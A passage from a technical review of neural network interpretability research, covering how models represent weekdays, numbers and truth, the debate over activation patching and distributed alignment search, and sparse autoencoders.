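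Gupta and colleagues then used prompts such as "The train leaves on Wednesday at around" and moved the activation for the day halfway to that of a neighbouring day. The hour the model predicted changed by less than 0.02 hours. They also pushed the activation equally far outside the plane of the circle, based on the difference between "late" and "early" prompts, and the predicted hour changed by one to two hours. So the model represents the time of day, but in a different direction.

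The gaps don't seem to represent uncertainty either. For sentences such as "Usually on Monday, sometimes on Tuesday, her flight leaves", activations mostly stayed in line with one of the two days and moved towards the centre of the circle as the wording became less certain. Gupta and colleagues conclude that the days behave more like seven separate states arranged in a circle than like a continuous ring. They acknowledge that weekdays, which have only seven values, may be unusually likely to look this way.

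Their result reopens the question of whether the days of the week are one two-dimensional feature or seven one-dimensional features with overlapping directions. It is easier to split seven isolated points than a continuous ring into parts that never occur together. Engels and colleagues had noted that activations between those for the days would strengthen their case for a single feature.

### Number lines and digits

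The obvious guess is that a model represents numbers along a line, with larger numbers further along. Zhu, Dai and Sui (2024), in *Language Models Encode the Value of Numbers Linearly*, tested this on Llama 2 models and Mistral 7B using addition problems with numbers of 2 to 10 digits. They trained linear probes to predict the logarithm of each number, because the numbers varied so much in size. The predictions correlated strongly with the true values, and a small neural network did no better than a linear probe. But at every layer, fewer than half of the predictions were within 1% of the true number, so a model that relied on readings this imprecise could not do exact arithmetic.

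Zhu and colleagues also pushed Mistral's activations along the probe's direction while the model wrote its answer. In the most responsive layers, the answer increased in 73% of cases. This shows that the direction affects the answer, but not that it controls the exact value, because any increase counted as a success.

Another of their experiments is easier to explain if the model represents each digit separately than if it represents the whole number along a line. In the problem 5678 + 1234, they replaced the activation for the 6 with one for a 9. The model answered 7212, the correct sum for 5978 + 1234, instead of 6912. This is less surprising in Mistral than it would be in a model that groups digits together, because Mistral receives each digit as a separate token.

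Levy and Geva (2024), in *Language Models Encode Numbers Using Digit Representations in Base 10*, noticed that language models' arithmetic errors look like errors in individual digits. For a sum whose correct answer is 833, they describe "633" or "823" as likelier mistakes than "834". When Llama 3 8B added seven numbers, most of its wrong answers were off by a multiple of 10 or 100. If the model represented numbers along a line, small errors would instead produce answers close to the correct one.

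Researchers trained a circular probe for each digit of numbers up to 2,000 and tested the probes on numbers left out of training. Each probe maps a model's activation to a point on a circle with ten equally spaced positions, one per digit value. The probes got every digit right for 91% of numbers in Llama 3 8B and 92% in Mistral 7B, averaged over all but the earliest layers. Llama has a single token for each number up to 999, so its digit representations aren't simply a result of how it splits text into tokens.

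A single circle with a position for each of the 2,000 values gave the right number less than 1% of the time. Comparing this with the result for base-10 digits is somewhat unfair, because neighbouring values on the single circle are only 0.18 degrees apart, whereas neighbouring digits are 36 degrees apart. Other bases are a better comparison, since base 9 and base 11 require about the same precision as base 10. Accuracy in most other bases was no more than about 20%.

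To test whether Llama uses the digit circles, Levy and Geva moved one digit to the opposite side of its circle, which adds 5 to it and drops any carry. For example, changing the tens digit of 375 should give 325. The model produced exactly the intended number in 10% to 15% of cases, depending on the digit, and came close in about half. A similar edit along a number line was exactly right less than 1% of the time. The digit circles therefore affect the output, but since most edits did not produce the exact number, the model may also represent the number in other ways.

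Later probes combined many waves of different lengths instead of using one circle per digit. *Pre-trained Language Models Learn Remarkably Accurate Representations of Numbers* (Kadlčík, Štefánik and colleagues, 2025) compared a wave-based probe with linear, logarithmic and binary ones on the embeddings of the numbers 0 to 999. Embeddings are the vectors a model assigns to tokens before its first layer. The wave-based probe did better than the other probes, and in most models it recovered numbers left out of its training data almost perfectly. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (Štefánik, Mickus and colleagues, 2025) showed that such probes also worked inside the models on ordinary text, such as recipes and medical notes.

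| Proposed form | Source | What counts as correct | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number line, with logarithms | Zhu and colleagues | within 1% of the number | below 50% |
| One circle for 2,000 values | Levy and Geva | exact number | below 1% |
| One circle per digit, most bases other than 10 | Levy and Geva | all digits | usually 20% or less |
| One circle per digit, base 10 | Levy and Geva | all digits | 91% and 92% |
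| Waves of several lengths | Štefánik and colleagues | exact number | above 90% in most tests |

The studies used different models and ranges of numbers, so only the three results from Levy and Geva are directly comparable.

The wave-based guess can also be wrong. Kadlčík and colleagues found that their probe did poorly on one model, OLMo 2 32B, whose embeddings showed little of the wave pattern, yet the model made errors on only 0.05% of addition problems. Someone who studied only this model with this probe might have concluded that it represents numbers badly. The form of the representation can also depend on training. In *Convergent Evolution* (2026), a circular probe for the last digit reached 84% accuracy on a model trained to add 9-digit numbers but only 11%, about chance, on one trained to add 3-digit numbers.

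### A helix that combines a line with circles

The line and the circles can both be part of the same representation. Kantamneni and Tegmark (2025), in *Language Models Use Trigonometry to Do Addition*, modelled the activation for a number $a$ between 0 and 99 as a weighted combination of

$$a,\quad \cos\frac{2\pi a}{T},\quad \sin\frac{2\pi a}{T} \qquad \text{for } T = 2, 5, 10, 100$$

A line together with one circle makes a helix, like a spiral staircase, so this combination of a line and four circles is called a generalised helix. The circle with period $T = 10$ represents the last digit, and the one with $T = 2$ represents whether the number is odd or even.

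Circles are useful for addition because angles add. On the circle with $T = 10$, the number 8 is at 288 degrees and 6 is at 216 degrees. The angles sum to 504 degrees, which is the same position as 144 degrees. That is the position of 4, the last digit of 14. On the circle with $T = 100$, the sum is 50.4 degrees, which corresponds to 14 itself but must be read more precisely. Circles with shorter periods can be used to correct small errors on the circle with the longer period.

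To test this account, Kantamneni and Tegmark gave GPT-J, an older open model, a prompt containing one number and replaced that number's activation with the value their formula gives for a different number. They measured how much this raised the model's score for the answer that would be correct for the second number.

| Replacement | $a + b$ | Whole-number division of $a$ by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| The actual activation | 8.34 | 5.48 |
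| Helix | 7.21 | 4.55 |
| Circles only | 6.83 | 4.25 |
| Polynomial in $a$, with no circles | 3.09 | 4.55 |

For addition, the circles accounted for most of the helix's effect, and the line added little. For division, a smooth curve without circles did as well as the helix, probably because the answer depends more on a number's rough size than on its last digit. The best form to search for therefore depends on the task. Kantamneni and Tegmark could not isolate the step in which the model combines two helices into one, so they have stronger evidence for how the model represents numbers than for its full method of addition.

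*Weber's Law in Transformer Magnitude Representations* (2026) offers more support for the line. It reports that the difference between two numbers' logarithms explains 55% to 63% of the variation in the distance between their representations, while the difference in their number of digits explains 8% to 15%. But the number of digits is different from the digits themselves, so this result isn't evidence against the circles. A model can also use a small part of a representation for exact arithmetic while most of the variation reflects size.

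### Truth and the word "not"

Even a feature with a simple true-or-false label may not lie along a single direction. In *The Geometry of Truth* (2023), Marks and Tegmark found a direction in the activations that separated true from false in simple factual statements, such as statements that a city is in a particular country. Probes trained on one topic often worked on another, and moving activations along the direction could make a model treat false statements as true. However, the direction for plain statements differed from the one for statements containing "not", and training on both kinds helped probes generalise.

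Bürger, Hamprecht and Nadler (2024), in *Truth is Universal*, explained this with two directions. Let $\tau$ be $+1$ for a true statement and $-1$ for a false one, and let $p$ be $+1$ for a plain statement and $-1$ for a negated one. Their model of the activation is approximately

$$h \approx \mu + \tau\, t_G + \tau p\, t_P$$

where $\mu$ is the average activation for the topic. The direction $t_G$ separates true from false in both kinds of statement, while $t_P$ reverses when the statement is negated. They found this pattern in several families of language models.

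The formula shows how a probe can fail. Among plain statements, $p$ is always $+1$, so the difference of means points along $t_G + t_P$. Among negated ones, it points along $t_G - t_P$. If the two directions are perpendicular, applying the plain direction to negated statements gives a separation proportional to

$$(t_G + t_P)\cdot(t_G - t_P) = |t_G|^2 - |t_P|^2$$

If $t_G$ and $t_P$ have equal lengths, this is zero and the probe performs at chance. If $t_P$ is longer, the probe systematically misclassifies negated statements. Training on equal numbers of plain and negated statements cancels $t_P$ and leaves $t_G$.

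The product $\tau p$ is an exclusive-or, like the colour of a disc in Othello. It is $+1$ when the statement would be true without the word "not", which for the statements about cities means that the city is in the named country. A network could learn this from how often the two names appear together. Someone who trained a probe only on statements without "not" could therefore call its direction "truth" when it partly represents an association between names.

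### When one direction is enough

A single direction is often good enough for prediction. A probe trained on both plain and negated statements can detect truth along $t_G$, and a linear probe can separate the weekend from the weekdays even when the days are arranged in a circle. A number-line probe can estimate how large a number is, which would be enough to flag unusually large payments. Linear probes are also easier to train and check than more complicated ones.

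We can lose control over a feature by representing it with a single direction. On the idealised circle of weekdays, adding the vector from Monday to Tuesday moves Monday to Tuesday. Adding the same vector again lands well outside the circle, at an angle between Tuesday and Wednesday. However many times we add it, the angle from Monday never passes 116 degrees, and Thursday is at 154, so moving through the week requires a rotation.

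Assuming a single direction can also mislead researchers about how the model will fail. A researcher who thought the model represented numbers along a line would expect wrong sums to be slightly too high or too low, and might not check for answers that are off by exactly 100. Similarly, a truth probe can score well on plain statements and still give reversed answers when statements contain the word "not".

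### Are all features directions, or only many of them?

In *The ‘strong’ feature hypothesis could be wrong*, Lewis Smith, an interpretability researcher at Google DeepMind, distinguishes two claims that people often conflate. The weak claim is that "some or many" of the features networks use are directions, and the strong claim is that all or nearly all of them are. Smith considers the weak claim well supported and the strong one much more speculative, because searches designed to find directions will mostly find directions, so finding many of them is little evidence about what else a network contains.

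Whether circles refute the strong claim depends on its wording. Engels and colleagues note that a circle still lies in a flat two-dimensional plane, so it is linear in a broader sense. They reject only the idea that every feature is one-dimensional. Smith's version requires a single direction for each feature, so a genuine circular feature would be a counterexample. Allowing features with any number of dimensions would avoid this counterexample, but the claim would then rule out much less.

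Smith also doubts that everything a network has learned must correspond to a feature. A chess program could follow the rule for moving knights through many small heuristics, without any part that represents the rule. A researcher who searched for a "knights move like this" direction would find nothing, even though the program never broke the rule.

The weak claim is enough to make a linear probe worth trying. But concluding from a failed probe that the network doesn't represent the feature requires something closer to the strong claim, and even that may not be enough. In *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store*, Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) separate the claim that a network stores features along directions from the claim that a linear probe can read them. Under superposition, recovering a feature may take a nonlinear method even if the feature is stored along its own direction.

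## Does changing the activations reveal a wrong guess?

A network may not use the information that a probe reads from its activations. For example, each MLP block in GPT-2 Small has 3,072 neurons but adds only 768 numbers to the residual stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of the neurons' activation space have no effect on later computation. A probe could find a direction among them that perfectly predicts a proposed feature, but changing the activations along that direction by any amount would leave the model's answers unchanged.

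### Removing, adding and copying a direction

To find out whether a network uses a direction, researchers change the activation while the network runs and watch the output. Let $h$ be the activation on the current input and $v$ a direction of length 1. A researcher can remove the direction, add more of it, or copy its value from a second input, whose activation is $h_s$:

$$\text{remove: } h - (v\cdot h)\,v \qquad \text{add: } h + \alpha v \qquad \text{copy: } h + (v\cdot h_s - v\cdot h)\,v$$

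Copying, also called activation patching, allows the most specific predictions. If a direction carries sentiment, copying its value from a favourable review into an unfavourable one should make the model treat the second review as favourable.

| Outcome | For the proposed feature | For its rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Removing the direction changes nothing | the network doesn't need this direction for the task | the same goes for any other feature along it |
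| Removing it harms the task | the direction contributes something | any feature that overlaps with the direction could be the one that matters |
| Adding it changes the output as predicted | the direction can affect the output | the network may never vary along it normally |
| Copying it changes the output as predicted | the direction can transfer a difference between the two inputs | any feature that differs between the same two inputs could explain the change |
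| Copying it changes nothing | if the feature differs between the inputs, it doesn't act through this direction alone | a feature with the same value in both inputs remains possible |

If changing the activations along a direction has no effect, that is evidence only against that direction. Makelov, Lange and Nanda point out in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?* (2023) that the network may also represent the feature somewhere else, or that normally inactive components may take over. A single direction is also not enough to capture a feature such as the day of the week, which some models arrange in a circle.

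### Learning which direction to copy

In *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations* (2023), Geiger, Wu and colleagues proposed distributed alignment search (DAS), which chooses directions by their effect on the output instead of by how well they predict labels.

The researcher first writes a simple algorithm for the task, with the proposed feature as an intermediate variable. For a pair of inputs, called the base and the source, the researcher computes the algorithm's answer on the base when this variable takes its value from the source. DAS then makes the matching change in the network. It rotates the base activation, replaces some of the rotated coordinates with those of the source, rotates back and runs the rest of the network. Gradient descent adjusts only the rotation, to make the network's answers agree with the algorithm's. The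 share of swaps on which they agree is the interchange intervention accuracy.

A tiny network from the same paper shows why the rotation matters. It decides whether two inputs are both 1, using the neurons

$$h_1 = 0.94x_1 - 0.34x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34x_1 + 0.94x_2$$

and answers yes if their sum exceeds 1.8. Suppose we guess that it represents $x_1$, and we copy from the source $(1,1)$ into the base $(0,1)$. The answer should become yes. Copying neuron $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, which is still a no. Rotating the activation by 20 degrees recovers $x_1$ and $x_2$ as separate coordinates, and copying the first of these gives 1.88, a yes.

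In a larger test, Geiger and colleagues trained a network to compare two pairs of objects and answer "true" if both pairs matched or neither did. They guessed that the network first computes whether each pair matches. For these two variables, DAS found directions with up to 100% accuracy, while a direct search over groups of neurons reached at most 60%. Accuracy for a rival guess, that the network stores the identity of the first object, never exceeded 55%, where chance is about 50%. The gap between the two guesses is large, although the scores come from the training data and from the best of three runs.

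### A perfect score for the wrong variable

DAS tests whether a direction can affect the output in the right way, but the researcher still chooses the variable in advance. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* (2025) calls this order "what-then-where". A later version of DAS, described in *Interpretability at Scale* (2023), learns how many coordinates to swap, but it too needs a variable first.

Geiger and colleagues found a case where the proposed variable was wrong despite a perfect score. They trained BERT to judge whether one sentence follows from another when they differ by one word, as in "someone in a taxi" and "someone in a car". The proposed variable was whether the first word entails the second, as "taxi" entails "car". DAS found a set of 256 directions in layer 9 with an accuracy of 100%.

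They then searched within those directions for separate representations of the two words, and swapping these gave an accuracy of 98%. The network was storing the words themselves, and those directions did not need to contain the relation between them. Swapping both words also swaps the relation, because any later step that compares the words will compare the new ones. The same check on the network that compared pairs of objects gave about 51%, so that network seemed to represent the match between two objects separately from the objects themselves.

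The score also depends on how much freedom the search has. On untrained networks that performed at chance, Geiger and colleagues could not raise the score when the hidden layer was small, but they could when it was orders of magnitude larger than the input. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, replaced the rotation with flexible nonlinear maps. They proved that, under fairly weak assumptions, such maps can match any network to any algorithm, and they reached 100% on language models with random weights. A high score is therefore informative only if the researcher restricts the maps, and restricting them to rotations assumes that the feature is linear.

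### Copying a direction the network doesn't use

DAS rewards any direction that has the right effect when swapped, even if the network does not normally use that direction to compute its output. Makelov and colleagues illustrate this with a network that returns its input $x$. Its hidden activation is $(x, 0, x)$, and its output is $2h_2 + h_3$. The table shows what happens when we copy the activation's component along various directions from the run on input 5 into the run on input 1.

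| Direction copied | Activation afterwards | Output |
|---|---|---|
| none | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(1,0,0)$ | $(5, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(0,1,0)$ | $(1, 0, 1)$ | 1 |
| $(0,0,1)$ | $(1, 0, 5)$ | 5 |
| $(1,1,0)/\sqrt2$ | $(3, 2, 1)$ | 5 |

The first coordinate tracks the input but doesn't affect the output, so Makelov and colleagues call it disconnected. The second could affect the output but is always zero, so they call it dormant. Copying either one alone doesn't change the output. Along the sum of the two coordinate directions, the two activations differ by $4/\sqrt2$, and copying that difference adds $(2,2,0)$, which sets the dormant coordinate to 2. The output is then exactly what it would be if this direction carried the input, although the network normally uses the third coordinate for that.

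Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026), in *Whose Effect Is It?*, give a formula that explains this more generally. If $\Delta$ is the difference between the source and base activations, and $g$ is the gradient of the output with respect to the activation, then

$$\text{effect of copying } v \;\approx\; (g\cdot v)\,(v\cdot\Delta)$$

The first factor measures how strongly $v$ affects the output, and the second measures how much the two inputs differ along $v$. For a mixed direction, the two factors can come from different parts of the activation. In the example, the factors are $\sqrt2$ and $4/\sqrt2$. Their product is 4, the full change from 1 to 5.

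Makelov and colleagues found a similar direction in GPT-2 Small. The model had to complete texts such as "Mary and John went to the store. John gave a book to", where the answer is "Mary". Earlier research had found that attention heads in layers 7 and 8 pass on which name came first, and that later heads use this to copy the right name. The MLP in layer 8 seemed to contribute little. The researchers ran DAS on this MLP and on the residual stream after layer 8 to find a single direction that carries the order of the names. They then measured how much copying activations along that direction reduced the model's preference for the correct name. A reduction of 100% removes the preference, and a larger one reverses it.

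| What they copied | MLP neurons, layer 8 | Residual stream after layer 8 |
|---|---|---|
| Learned direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Learned direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Whole activation | −8% | 123.6% |

In the MLP, removing the disconnected part eliminated most of the effect, and copying all the neurons at once slightly strengthened the correct answer. In the residual stream, all three interventions had similar effects. This contrast is good evidence that the MLP direction does not carry the signal in normal use. Overfitting is an unlikely explanation, because the test texts used new names and templates. A search in an MLP with random weights attached at the same place found a direction with a larger effect, which suggests that such directions depend more on where the MLP is than on what it has learned.

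### Is it an illusion?

Makelov and colleagues called the result an "interpretability illusion". Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, rejected the term in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* and argued that these directions simply reflect the network's geometry.

They first argued that the test for an illusion also rejects genuine directions. In the toy network, the third coordinate splits into a disconnected part, $(0,-0.4,0.8)$, and a remainder, $(0,0.4,0.2)$. Copying along the remainder moves the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the third coordinate appears to fail the test even though it carries the signal.

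The calculation in this example uses the remainder at its reduced length of 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues rescale it to length 1. Wu and colleagues say that rescaling would make the loss worse, but the rescaled vector gives an output of 5, which is the full effect. The mixed direction also passes the test, because only one direction in this network's hidden space affects the output, and removing the disconnected part leaves that same direction in both cases. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

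A deeper disagreement concerns which coordinates to treat as real. Makelov and colleagues concede that, after a suitable rotation of the toy network's hidden space, the mixed direction is the one that carries the signal. The MLP in GPT-2 could also contain two directions that both carry the order of the names and normally cancel out, and copying only one would stop them from canceling. They consider this unlikely, since nearly every MLP between two communicating parts of a model would need such a pair. Their argument also assumes that MLPs and attention heads are meaningful units, so researchers shouldn't mix coordinates across them.

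Wu and colleagues also thought the evidence from GPT-2 was weak, because copying the MLP direction changed the model's answer in only 4.2% of cases. Makelov and colleagues had already argued in their own paper that several components contribute to the answer, so one that removes almost half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer. When Wu and colleagues repeated the search, they got about 4% for the MLP and 70% for the residual stream, close to the original 4.2% and 74.8%. Both groups therefore doubt that the MLP holds the order of the names, but they disagree about whether a careful user of DAS would have been misled.

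Tanyel and Ayvaz asked why copying a learned direction so often has a larger effect than copying the whole activation that contains it. On one set of published tests, the typical DAS score was two to three times the score for copying the whole activation. This can happen when the rest of the activation pushes the output the other way, and training that rewards larger effects favours such directions. When they instead trained DAS to match the effect of replacing the whole input, most of the excess just before the output disappeared across 14 models. They recommend reporting the effect of the whole activation next to that of any learned direction.

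By this standard, even the residual-stream direction in the table is somewhat inflated, at 140.7% against 123.6%, though it passes the other checks. An excess is a reason to distrust the size of an effect, but it doesn't prove that the direction is wrong. *Decomposing Representation Space into Interpretable Subspaces with Unsupervised Learning* (2025) searches the residual stream, as Makelov and colleagues recommend, for groups of directions that share little information with one another. It copies them between inputs only after finding them, so the search doesn't reward directions for their effect.

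### Finding a fact and editing it

Many researchers check where a model stores something by editing that place and seeing whether the behaviour changes, as Dai and colleagues did with "knowledge neurons". In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether a fact is best edited where it seems to be stored.

They used 652 facts that GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters, completed correctly. To locate a fact, they added noise to the name of its subject so that the model no longer gave the right answer. They then restored the original MLP activations in a few adjacent layers and measured how much of the answer's probability this recovered. To edit the fact, they used ROME, which changes the weights of one MLP layer so that the model gives a new, false answer.

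If the location mattered, edits should have worked better in layers where restoring the activations had a larger effect. The correlation between these two was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and near zero in most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in how well edits worked, and adding the effect of restoring the activations raised this only to 94.8%.

ROME's average score at layer 6 was 99%, so there was little variation to explain. But Hase and colleagues also tried other editing methods and other goals, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. In those tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation on average. That left much more for the location results to explain, but they never added more than 3.2 percentage points.

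Hase and colleagues concluded that one method finds where the model carries information about a fact, while the other finds where a change can override it. Makelov and colleagues suggest that an edit can work in a layer that doesn't store the fact by acting through a dormant direction, as in the toy network. In a range of layers in GPT-2 XL, they closely approximated ROME's edits by changing activations along a single direction. When they removed the disconnected part of that direction, almost none of the effect remained.

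This weakens a common argument for naming neurons or layers after facts. It shows that successful edits are poor evidence for the method used to locate facts, but not that the method was wrong. The evidence comes from short English prompts and from models that are small by current standards.

### Inputs that separate two descriptions

Interventions are better at rejecting a guess about a feature than at confirming one. If changing a direction never affects the relevant behaviour, the researcher can reject the claim that the network uses that direction for the task, even if the direction predicts the label perfectly. If the output does change as predicted, the researcher still can't rule out other descriptions of the direction that predict the same change.

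Changing the activations may not reveal that the supposed athlete neuron is really a sports neuron. Copying its value from a profile of a tennis player into an article about gardening might make the model write about matches and scores. We would expect this whether the neuron represents athletes or sport, so repeating the experiment with a thousand more athlete profiles wouldn't distinguish the two. Copying the value from an article about stadium financing would distinguish them, because only a sports neuron should still have this effect. Similarly, the edits to the Othello network could not show whether it represented a disc's colour or its owner.

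Kadu, Kalyanasundaram and Krishnan (2026) state in *What Can Activation Patching Actually Establish?* that an experiment can separate two hypotheses only if they differ on some activation it produces. They applied this rule to pairs of components, where changing one component at a time may never produce the combinations on which two explanations differ. In 171 of 185 runs on three language models, the mean squared difference between two such explanations was more than ten times larger when they changed both components together. Changing both doesn't always overturn the simpler account. For two of the attention heads that GPT-2 uses to pick the right name, changing the earlier head altered the later one's effect by only 2.62% in the median run.

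A researcher can apply this rule before running the network by listing the rival descriptions and checking which pairs of inputs distinguish them. The entailment direction in BERT passed every swap test until Geiger and colleagues thought to test for the two words separately. As with the negative examples for a probe, the test can rule out only the rivals that someone has thought of.

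## What do searches that begin without a guess find?

In an open-ended search, researchers name features only after finding them, and some of these features would have been hard to guess.

### Fine detail on one side, coarse on the other

Schubert and colleagues (2021) were cataloguing the early layers of InceptionV1, an image classifier, when they came across a family of neurons they had no reason to expect. The fifteen neurons, described in *High-Low Frequency Detectors*, are all in one layer and respond to fine detail on one side of a small region and coarse or blurred texture on the other. The name comes from vision research, where fine detail has a high spatial frequency and coarse texture a low one.

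To check this description, they started from random noise and adjusted an image's pixels to make a neuron fire as strongly as possible. The resulting images had fine detail on one side only. They also looked at the photographs that most activated one of the neurons. These included a microphone's latticework and a hummingbird's head feathers, both against blurred backgrounds. Finally, they generated artificial patterns, varying the angle of the border and the ratio between the two frequencies. Each neuron preferred a limited range of angles, and together the neurons covered all 360 degrees.

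The best evidence comes from the network's weights. The detectors' strongest connections from the preceding layer are from two groups of neurons, one that responds to fine textures and one to coarse textures. A neuron that detects fine detail on the left has positive weights from the first group on the left and negative weights on the right, with the opposite pattern of weights from the second group. All the detectors use the same two groups in different spatial arrangements. This pattern explains how the network computes the feature, and it doesn't depend on which images the researchers chose to test. Schubert and colleagues found similar neurons in three other image networks, about 30% of the way through the layers in each.

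These neurons often fire at the edge of an object, because photographs often show a sharp subject against a blurred background. They also fire where the brushed metal of an MP3 player meets its shiny screen, and on the text of a watermark, and they would presumably miss the boundary between two equally detailed objects. A researcher who started with a guess might well have assumed that they detect object boundaries, and a boundary probe that relied on them could score well despite these errors.

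An intervention could make the wrong name look more convincing, because the next layer uses these neurons, along with edges and differences in colour, to detect object boundaries. Of the 20 neurons in that layer most strongly connected to them, eight help detect boundaries of some kind.

Ding, Tran and colleagues (2023), in *Bipartite Invariance in Mouse Primary Visual Cortex*, found a partly similar response in mice. Some neurons respond to a fixed pattern in one part of their visual field and to a texture in the neighbouring part, wherever the texture's elements fall. In the natural images that activated these neurons strongly, the line between the two parts tended to follow object boundaries marked by a change in spatial frequency.

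### A neuron for numbers of people

Language models contain similarly specific neurons. *Softmax Linear Units* (Elhage, Hume and colleagues, 2022) describes one that appears to fire on numbers, whether digits or words, only when they are used to count people. A search for a "number" neuron would probably have missed it, because it doesn't fire on prices, dates or page numbers. The paper also describes three neurons that fire on the word "die", one each in German, Dutch and Afrikaans, none of which fires on the English verb.

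These neurons were in models that Elhage and colleagues had designed to be easier to understand. A standard transformer applies the same function to each neuron separately, whereas theirs used

$$\mathrm{SoLU}(x) = x \cdot \mathrm{softmax}(x)$$

where softmax turns the values of all the neurons into positive shares that add up to 1. If one neuron has the value 4 and three others have the value 0, the 4 barely changes. If all four have the value 1, each gets a share of one quarter and falls to 0.25. A feature that occupies a single neuron therefore keeps most of its strength, while one spread over many neurons shrinks.

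To measure the effect, evaluators read passages in which a neuron fired strongly, without knowing which kind of model the neuron came from. They had one or two minutes to find a rule that explained at least 80% of the strongest activations. In models with up to 40 layers, they succeeded for about 60% of neurons in the new design and 35% in the standard one. In a 64-layer model, the figures were 42% and 33%.

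Elhage and colleagues later lost confidence in this measure, because a neuron can have one clear meaning when it fires strongly and several others when it fires weakly. Their design may encourage this, because another step in the same layer rescales the activations, so features that the new function has shrunk can regain their strength and still affect the rest of the network.

The evidence for the neuron that counts people is much weaker than the evidence for high-low frequency detectors. The neuron's name is based on the passages that activate it, and Elhage and colleagues did not try to be rigorous or systematic in this part of their work.

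### Chess concepts in AlphaZero

Two studies of AlphaZero, a chess program, show what each kind of search can find. In *Acquisition of Chess Knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2021) started with concepts that people already use, such as material balance and king safety. They took scores for many of these concepts from Stockfish, a conventional chess program that evaluated positions by adding up such scores. They then trained linear probes to predict the scores from the network's activations at different depths and at many points during training. Many of the concepts became predictable within the first tens of thousands of training steps, although AlphaZero learned only from games against itself.

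Schut, Tomašev and colleagues (2023), in *Bridging the Human-AI Knowledge Gap*, looked for concepts that human experts might not have. AlphaZero searches through possible continuations before it moves. For a given position, Schut and colleagues compared the continuation it preferred with a worse one and looked for a direction $v$ that satisfied

$$v \cdot h_t^{+} \;\ge\; v \cdot h_t^{-}$$

at every step $t$, where $h_t^{+}$ is the activation in the better continuation and $h_t^{-}$ the activation in the worse one. They kept only the directions that passed two further tests. A weaker version of AlphaZero had to improve after training on positions that illustrate the direction, and the direction had to be easier to build from activations on AlphaZero's games than from activations on human games.

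Four leading grandmasters then tried to solve positions that illustrate these concepts, studied AlphaZero's solutions, and tried again with new positions. All four did better the second time. Four players are too few to show whether the improvement came from the concepts or from practising on unusual positions.

McGrath and colleagues' probes could find only concepts that a person or program could label. Schut and colleagues did not have to name their concepts, since the grandmasters learned from examples, which avoided one common source of error. But their search still assumed that a concept lies along a single direction and that it separates better play from worse.

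### How a sparse autoencoder works

Inspecting every neuron in a large language model by hand is impractical, especially if many neurons respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) learns a new set of directions to inspect instead.

An autoencoder is a network that learns to reproduce its own input. Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknown Concepts*, describe the usual sparse versions, which all have roughly this form for an activation $h$:

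$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(h - b_{\text{pre}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat h = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

The first step turns the activation into a list of values $z_1, \dots, z_M$, none of them negative. Each column of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is a learned direction. The reconstruction $\hat h$ adds up these directions, each multiplied by its value, plus a fixed offset. Training adjusts the matrices and offsets to make

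$$\|h - \hat h\|^2 + \lambda \sum_{i=1}^{M} |z_i|$$

as small as possible on average. The first term penalises inaccurate reconstructions, and the second pushes most of the values towards zero. Some versions drop the second term and simply keep the $k$ largest values.

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) usually has many more directions than the activations have coordinates. Google DeepMind has trained SAEs with about 131,000 directions on a layer of Gemma 2 9B, whose activations have 3,584 coordinates. The training data are unlabeled activations from ordinary text. After training, researchers name a direction by looking at the words and passages where its value is high.

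The second term reflects the assumption that any one sentence involves only a few concepts, even though a large collection of documents may involve a huge number. If the model stores those concepts as overlapping directions, a search for the shortest accurate description of each activation may recover them.

### SAEs do poorly on concepts people already have in mind

If SAEs recover a model's features, they should also help in an ordinary search for a guessed feature. Kantamneni and colleagues (2025), in *Are Sparse Autoencoders Useful?*, tested this on 113 yes-or-no tasks, such as whether a name belongs to a basketball player. They compared probes on a model's activations with probes on the SAE values for the same activations. They also tested difficult conditions, including very few examples, wrong labels and test data that differed from the training data. The SAE probes sometimes did better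 on individual datasets, but adding them to the other available methods brought no consistent improvement.

The interpretability team at Google DeepMind reached a similar result in 2025 on a more practical task. They used 4,046 examples to train probes on Gemma 2 9B to recognise requests with harmful intent. They then tested the probes on 3,850 requests from different sources, some with unfamiliar jailbreaks (text meant to get around a model's refusals). They expected a probe that used only a few SAE directions to transfer better than an ordinary one, because it would have fewer chances to pick up accidental differences between harmful and harmless requests.

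Instead, ordinary linear probes were almost perfect on both sets of requests. Probes that used at least five SAE directions were nearly as good on familiar kinds of request but transferred less well. Training the SAEs on conversations narrowed the gap but did not close it. The gap exists partly because an SAE's reconstruction leaves out some of the information in the activation.

The SAEs may have found the right features despite these results. Suppose the model represents a category close but not identical to harmful intent, such as requests it has learned to refuse. An SAE that recovered this feature exactly would disagree with the labels wherever the two categories differ, while an ordinary probe could combine many features to match the labels more closely. The DeepMind researchers acknowledged this possibility but still counted the result against SAEs, since people want to recognise harmful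 requests.

Peng and colleagues cite another evaluation, covering 500 concepts, in which four simpler methods detected concepts better than SAEs did. Prompting also worked better than increasing the matching SAE value for making a model write about a chosen concept. Peng and colleagues argue that all these tests use SAEs for the wrong job, because a person specifies the concept first and the method has to detect it or act on it. They think SAEs are most useful for finding concepts that nobody has specified, such as what distinguishes headlines that attract many readers.

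In an earlier study, Movva and colleagues trained SAEs on numerical representations of whole texts to answer questions of this kind. From speeches in the US Congress, the SAEs learned concepts that nobody had to list in advance, including the postal service, people named Katie or Kathryn, and criticism of inaction by Congress. This result describes a collection of texts and does not show that a language model uses the same concepts in its own computations.

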